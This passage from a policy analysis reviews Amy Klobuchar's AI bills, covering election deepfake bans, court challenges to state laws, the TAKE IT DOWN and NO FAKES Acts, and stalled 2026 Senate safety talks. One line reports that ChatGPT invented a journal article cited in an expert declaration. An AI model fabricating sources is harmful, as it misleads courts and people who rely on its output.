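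California's companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down on a different ground, declaring in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that the law conflicted with Section 230, the platforms' liability shield.

### Minnesota's law and the other states

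Klobuchar praised Minnesota's deepfake law on the Senate floor. The 2023 text makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. It applies only if the person sharing the deepfake knows, or reasonably should know, that it is fake. In 2024, legislators added a requirement that state and local candidates who violate the law forfeit their nomination or office.

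Kohls challenged the law together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had voted for it. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled against their request for a preliminary injunction. The court found that Kohls had no standing because he had labeled his video as parody, so a reasonable person would not believe it and the law did not cover it. Franson had standing because she had reshared Musk's post, which carried no label, but the judges thought she had waited too long, sixteen months, to seek an injunction. They did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

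The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents Kohls, objected in its petition for rehearing that the word "parody" was in the video's title and not in the video itself. It argued that the statute depends only on how realistic a video is. According to the institute's case page, *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024, since updated), the Eighth Circuit denied rehearing, and the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a suit by Musk's company X.

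X's suit has also moved slowly, and the law's constitutionality was still undecided in September 2026. In July 2025 the trial court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let its Section 230 claim proceed, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains. On 2 December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing to bring the Section 230 claim, FindLaw reported. X then amended its complaint. By September 2026 Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, was seeking dismissal, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

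Other states have had mixed results. Gardner and Cleland count 31 states with election deepfake laws. They report that a court struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, while Texas's 2019 ban remains in force. Texas's ban covers only fabricated videos distributed within 30 days of an election with intent to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result, and nobody has challenged it the way Kohls challenged California's. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's new law.

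### Which reasoning applies to Klobuchar's bills

The deepfake ban avoids several of the faults Mendez found in California's law, but it is broader in one respect than either state's.

| | California's AB 2839 | Minnesota's law | Klobuchar's deepfake ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Officials and any recipient | Prosecutors, plus the depicted person and affected candidates, who can seek injunctions | Candidates and the FEC |
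| Parody | Legal only with a label | No exception, but labeled parody is not covered | Exempt without a label |
| Period | 120 days before an election to 60 days after | 90 days before an election or convention, and during absentee voting | All year |
| Effect or purpose | Likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result | Intended to injure a candidate or influence the result | Meant to influence an election or raise money |

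Strict scrutiny would almost certainly apply to the ban, because it singles out speech by subject and by whether it is false. The ban also sets different rules for broadcasters, newspapers and everyone else, and Mendez counted similar distinctions against California. But it covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, so his finding of viewpoint discrimination would not apply, and neither would his objection to letting any recipient sue. He suggested that California could limit lawsuits to candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech, but Klobuchar's bill doesn't require proof of harm before a court issues an injunction.

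The ban's biggest legal problems are its lack of a harm requirement and the counterspeech argument. The government would have to show that rebuttals, fact-checks and existing defamation law would not be enough. Ellison tried to prove this for Minnesota with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a professor who studies deception. The declaration cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, and Provinzino excluded all of it.

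The parody exemption makes the ban easier to defend, but the Harris video shows that it could be awkward to apply. The Eighth Circuit noted evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting US senator had thought the video realistic. The court did not name them, but according to Kohls's lawyers, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Klobuchar had complained about the video. The Minnesota case depended on whether each post carried a label. Klobuchar's bill instead exempts media that "constitutes satire or parody", so a realistic parody would probably remain exempt even after someone removed the label and shared it as real.

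The AB 2655 ruling matters much less because Klobuchar's bills place no removal duty on platforms, and Congress, unlike a state, could change Section 230.

The ruling on labels is the part of *Kohls v. Bonta* most relevant to the disclaimer bill. Klobuchar said her notice would "especially help in cases of parody", but Judge Mendez thought forced labels on parody were unconstitutional. He declined to apply the more lenient campaign finance test, though California's law was not limited to paid ads, while Klobuchar's bill is. He also cited an appeals ruling against a San Francisco warning that took up 20 percent of an advertisement. For video, the U.S. Senate text sets out a format that is guaranteed to be sufficient. It includes a four-second spoken notice, which would fill over a quarter of a fifteen-second ad. Advertisers could use a shorter notice but would risk a dispute over whether it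 was conspicuous enough. The bill would be safer if it exempted parody and allowed a brief notice in short ads.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 and 2026 campaigns

The evidence from 2024 does not show that deepfakes changed an election. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide, drawn from a database kept by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases, and they judged that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI. The sample contains only cases that journalists noticed, and the review didn't measure what voters believed.

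Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who supports stronger safeguards, wrote in a 2026 letter to technology companies that the fake Biden robocall and Russian fakes about a vice-presidential candidate had largely failed to affect the elections. He warned that the tools had improved greatly since then. Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* reports on the letter and counts at least 15 campaign ads with AI-generated content between November 2025 and spring 2026.

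Klobuchar's ban would have covered few of the best-known election deepfakes. In Massachusetts, Republican Brian Shortsleeve's campaign for governor ran a radio ad in which a synthetic version of Governor Maura Healey's voice spoke lines she never said. This is the kind of fake that worries Klobuchar, but her ban covers only federal candidates. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes an ad in the California governor's race that showed Newsom operating a robotic Democratic Party machine. The ban would not have covered this ad for the same reason, and few viewers would have mistaken it for real footage.

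In Texas, Senator John Cornyn's campaign used AI to put his primary opponent, Ken Paxton, into a parody of the song "Love Shack". The ban would exempt the parody. A Senate Republican account posted an attack ad with a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the same seat. This ad is the most likely of the four to violate the ban, although that would depend on whether viewers believed it.

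None of this evidence measures how many votes the ads changed, if any. That gap has limited legal effect, because Mendez found a compelling interest without proof that a deepfake had decided an election. It matters more when Congress weighs the benefits of a year-round ban against its harm to speech.

### Whether AI labels work

Two studies suggest that labels can hurt the candidate who uses them and fail to stop a fake from influencing viewers. In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested AI disclaimers on political ads in an online experiment with about 1,000 Americans. The labels lowered participants' opinion of the candidate who had made the ad. This effect might deter campaigns from using deepfakes, but it would also penalize a campaign that disclosed using AI for a harmless background, while a fraudster who left off the label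 would avoid the penalty.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, reports three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first received a warning that the video was fake. Many of those who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt. The videos were not campaign ads, and voters who already have opinions about a politician may respond differently.

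If the result holds for politics, the notices required by Klobuchar's disclaimer bill may not undo the harm of a convincing fake. Only the ban could stop the fake from spreading, but it is harder to defend under the First Amendment than the disclaimer bill.

### The AI Ads Act and a technology-neutral law

Two California Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, took a different approach in July 2026 with the AI Ads Act, which would amend the federal ban on impersonating campaigns. According to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026), the bill would extend the ban to material made wholly or partly with AI and to anyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate, a party committee or another political organization. It would also remove the requirement that the misrepresentation be damaging. Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Campaign Legal Center support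 the bill.

The act would close much of the gap that Trevor Potter described to Klobuchar's committee in 2023. Because it builds on an existing ban on fraud, it should also be easier to defend than a ban on a new category of media. But a fake that shows a candidate doing something disgraceful does not necessarily claim to come from that candidate's campaign, so the act might miss it. The FEC enforces the existing ban, and a candidate who needed a quick court order would be better off with the right to sue in Klobuchar's bill.

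Gardner and Cleland would punish specific deceptions, such as impersonating a candidate or lying about how to vote, whether someone used an AI-cloned voice or hired an actor. Their version would require intent to deceive voters or keep them from voting, apply only shortly before voting, and focus on campaigns, committees and paid consultants. It would protect parody and news reporting. Klobuchar's ban also protects both, but it has no time limit and applies to everyone. A time limit would be the easiest of their ideas for a future sponsor to adopt.

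The proposal would cover false information about polling places and voting dates, which Klobuchar's bills mostly don't address and which Mendez named as a possible subject for a narrower law. Its focus on professional campaigners is less convincing, because a volunteer or an anonymous supporter can spread a fake just as widely, and federal law doesn't currently cover them.

Existing laws against deception have not always worked either. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the Biden robocall $6 million, but when New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. The defense argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. The second argument would have failed under Klobuchar's ban, because Biden had raised enough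 money to count as a candidate under federal law.

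## Klobuchar's positions on wider AI regulation

Klobuchar has had more success with legislation against non-political deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, her bill with Ted Cruz on intimate images, passed the House 409–2 and became law on 19 May 2025. Cruz had voted against her election bills a year earlier. He chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's AI legislation, and has since worked with her on some of that legislation and opposed her on some.

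### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. It covers real photographs and AI fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. For fakes of adults, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or caused it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three for images of minors.

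Social media companies and similar websites must remove such images within 48 hours after a victim notifies them, according to *Klobuchar, Capito Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act*, from Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. Congress gave them a year to set up a removal procedure, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the requirement.

In her December 2025 New York Times essay, *State A.I. Laws Keep Us Safe. Trump's Next Move Could Upend That*, Klobuchar called the Take It Down Act "a good model" because it makes platforms take content down. She added that it "doesn't scratch the surface" of AI's other risks. Her bill to ban election deepfakes has no such removal requirement.

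The model would be hard to apply to political speech. A moderator can usually see that an image is sexual, but may not be able to tell within two days whether a campaign video is a fraud or a parody. Even for intimate images, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the short deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful material without checking the complaint. A campaign could exploit this by sending false notices about an opponent's ads just before an election.

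### The NO FAKES Act and the deepfake of Klobuchar

The NO FAKES Act would go beyond sexual images by giving people a federal intellectual property right in their own voice and likeness, as McDermott explains in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Klobuchar introduced the 2025 version with Democrat Chris Coons of Delaware and Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Under that version, a person could license the right, leave it to heirs and sue anyone who published an unauthorized AI replica. Platforms would have to remove a replica after receiving notice. The bill exempted news reporting, commentary, satire and parody.

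Klobuchar argued for these protections in the New York Times in August 2025, after a deepfake of her spread online. Someone had altered footage of her at a Senate hearing so that she seemed to make vulgar remarks about a jeans ad starring the actress Sydney Sweeney. The clip drew more than a million views. She wrote that TikTok removed it and Meta labeled it as AI, while X did neither and suggested she try to get a Community Note added.

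It is unclear whether either of her bills would have helped her. The deepfake ban applies only to fakes meant to influence an election or raise money, and that intent would be hard to prove for a clip about jeans. The NO FAKES Act fits the case better because it has no such condition. But the person who made the clip could have called it satire, and X would then have had to decide whether to accept that claim.

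The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026. The bill, now numbered S. 4591, would protect all Americans, not only performers, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that platforms would have to take down deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed.

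Cruz then appears to have blocked the NO FAKES Act on the Senate floor. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, reports that on 30 September he alone blocked a Blackburn bill that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. That description fits the NO FAKES Act. Cruz sits on the Judiciary Committee, so its unanimous vote did not guarantee unanimous consent on the floor.

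### The 2023 bill with John Thune, and two narrower bills

Klobuchar's broadest early AI bill was the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which she and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced in November 2023. It sorted AI systems mainly by what people used them for:

- **Generative AI on large internet platforms:** The platform would have to tell users when it used AI to generate content they saw.
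- **"High-impact" systems:** These make decisions that significantly affect a person's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance. A company deploying one would have to send the Commerce Department a transparency report on its purpose, data and safety measures.
- **"Critical-impact" systems:** These include systems that run critical infrastructure, identify people from biometric data without their consent or inform criminal justice decisions. Companies would have to assess the risks and certify that they met the department's standards.

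Companies would have certified their own systems, without approval from an independent tester. The department would have set the standards with help from an advisory committee. It could have fined violators $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and for intentional violations it could also have stopped a company from deploying critical-impact systems.

The Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, but it never became law. On the same day as the committee's approval, Deb Fischer blocked Klobuchar's two election bills on the Senate floor.

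Klobuchar has also written bills on specific commercial harms. Her Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act would let courts presume illegal price-fixing when competitors share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm to raise prices. The Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, which she introduced with Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia in December 2025, would ban using AI to copy anyone's voice or image with intent to defraud.

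### The 2026 negotiations on an AI safety bill

Thune became Senate majority leader in 2025, which made him a far more valuable partner. By the summer of 2026, he and Klobuchar were working on a successor to their earlier bill. On 30 July, she said they would advance it "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, 2026). Cruz had cancelled a committee markup planned for before the recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

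Pressure for a bill grew in September. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

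The central proposal was a "duty of care", which would make developers of the most advanced models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that companies would have to design their products with that goal. The government could also block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. One Senate aide gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example of the risks.

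Three days later, Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described how the duty might work. The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Developers would also have to assess and report serious risks, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026).

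The draft reached much further than the 2023 bill.

| | 2023 bill | 2026 draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Sensitive uses of AI | The most advanced models |
| Main danger | Unfair decisions and unsafe systems | Catastrophes, such as weapons design |
| Company's duty | Report on systems and certify some of them | Take reasonable care, and assess and report risks |
| Government testing | Department sets standards for self-certification | Auditors may test models themselves |
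| Power to stop a system | After an intentional violation | Before release, if the model is deemed unsafe |

These terms came from anonymous Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The senators had published no text and were still negotiating how much power the government would have. The strength of the duty would depend on which precautions counted as "reasonable", which was also unclear. If the bill left the word undefined, companies would learn what it required only from the commerce secretary's demands or later court rulings.

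Klobuchar told Reuters that she wanted "government oversight of the greatest risks posed by AI models" and that developers should have to "work with government experts to verify and test models". In that statement, she didn't mention blocking releases or overriding state laws. Cruz described the aim more narrowly, as dealing with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

### Who disagreed, and how the talks stalled

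Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted stronger rules. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that she posted her concerns on X on 9 September. She called for scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to assist cyberattacks or weapons development. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that she also opposed both a "light-touch" approach and overriding state laws with a federal standard that was too weak.

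Cantwell had given feedback earlier but was not part of the negotiations when Roll Call reported on them. Her position still mattered because Cruz said action by his committee on a bill depended on bipartisan agreement. Klobuchar's phrase "government experts" could refer to the laboratories or to the Commerce Department's own AI researchers, so it was unclear who should do the testing.

Republican leaders were also divided. Thune called the bill the "right approach", but his deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no solution that would get a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over the companies, which suggested he would not sign a bill.

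The talks had stopped by 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he still wanted to proceed but had no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. The disagreement over substance probably mattered more than the limited time before the election, since a committee can hold a markup in a day once its members agree on a text.

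Other senators also failed to advance their proposals. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked Mark Warner's separate safety bill. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a "kill switch" that AI companies would control. He thought a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026).

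His prediction has held so far. In late November, Faisal's *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (2026) found that no consensus bill had emerged and attributed this to committees competing to take the lead. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who had cosponsored the 2023 bill, asked the candidates for Senate majority leader to put AI safety on their agenda for the first day of the new Congress.

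Klobuchar could take part in the lame-duck session until she leaves the Senate. At a press conference on 4 November, she avoided questions about when she would resign (MPR News, *Klobuchar holds first press conference as governor-elect*, 2026). Her term as governor starts the day after the current Congress ends, so she doesn't need to leave early. But any new bill would have only weeks to pass both chambers, and would then need the signature of a president who opposes new rules.

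### State laws and preemption

Klobuchar opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that House Republicans put in their 2025 budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after Blackburn abandoned a compromise with him. Supporters tried and failed later that year to attach a similar provision to the annual defense bill.

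Trump then said he would replace state laws by executive order. Klobuchar responded in her December 2025 essay that states had acted because Congress had not, citing examples such as Tennessee's law on AI copies of artists' voices and Utah's on telling people when they are dealing with AI. She wrote that after Congress had passed standards, "it should be for Congress to decide whether to pre-empt state laws", but that states should keep their protections until "strong, enforceable federal standards" existed.

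Nine months later, Reuters reported that the safety bill she was negotiating would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. This fits the condition she had set, as long as the federal standards are strong, even though it looks like a reversal. Unlike the moratorium, which would have overridden state laws without setting any federal safety standards, the draft bill would also have created federal duties.

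Reuters' sources also described a narrower override than some headlines implied. They said the draft would override only state AI laws on particular risks, such as weapons design, whereas Stan wrote simply that it would override state AI laws. On the sources' description, state laws on political deepfakes, cloned voices and chatbots for children would mostly remain in force. The laws most likely to be overridden would be those aimed at the largest AI developers, such as California's SB 53, which requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

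The senators had not settled the details that would determine whether the bill met her condition. The federal standard would be stronger than California's if the government could demand proof, test models and block a release. But if "reasonable" care meant whatever a company already did, Congress would be replacing an enforceable state law with a weaker federal one. Cantwell's objection to preemption was close to the test Klobuchar had set out in her essay.

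Klobuchar wrote in the essay that new uses of AI would always lead states to act before Washington did, and that the country should encourage this. That position is harder to reconcile with the draft, because an override with no end date would prevent states from responding to new dangers in the areas it covered. The House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would limit its override of state laws on AI development to three years.

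Klobuchar had already accepted some preemption in the NO FAKES Act. The 2025 version would have created a single federal right that overrode many future state laws on AI replicas, but it exempted existing laws and those on sexual or election deepfakes. She objects mainly to removing state protections before Congress has replaced them.

### Catastrophic risk, innovation and jobs

Klobuchar's emphasis has moved from the misuse of AI toward the dangers of the most powerful models. In 2023 she focused mostly on election fakes and misinformation, and her bill with Thune dealt with high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. By September 2026 she was talking about "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and asking for government tests.

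The December 2025 essay falls between these positions. Klobuchar quoted AI leaders' warning about human extinction to accuse them of inconsistency, since some were now lobbying against rules. She also asked why anyone should believe companies were close to superintelligence if they could not comply with "a handful of state laws". Her own examples of harm were scams, stolen voices, political fakes and the suicides of children who had confided in chatbots. She mentioned national security risks only briefly.

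Klobuchar has consistently acknowledged AI's benefits. When she and Thune introduced their 2023 bill, she said AI offered great benefits along with serious risks. In the 2025 essay she called possible cures for cancer, energy advances and individually tailored education "truly game-changing", though still distant for many Americans. She has generally presented safety rules as compatible with innovation. Thune made the same case for their bill in September 2026, when he said the country could have guardrails without losing its lead in AI.

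Jobs became more prominent in her campaign for governor. In August 2026 she proposed doubling apprenticeships and training more people for "AI proof jobs, like healthcare", as Coen reported in *Amy Klobuchar comments on plans if elected governor* (2026). The plan would help workers adapt to AI without limiting how employers use it. It assumes that health care jobs are safe from AI, which is more plausible for nurses and home health aides than for people who process medical records or bills.

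In the same interview she said data centers had raised electricity rates and hurt the environment, and that local communities should decide whether to accept them. She objected to the non-disclosure agreements that keep some projects secret. MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar has a long list of campaign promises* (2026), published two weeks after her victory, includes a pledge to ban local governments from signing such agreements with technology companies. Voters in several Minnesota towns ousted local officials over data centers on the day they elected her.

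The ban would give residents more information about proposed data centers but would not regulate the AI models running in them. Klobuchar may be able to go further as governor, because her party is poised to control both chambers of the legislature in 2027. But a federal law overriding state rules would limit what she could sign.
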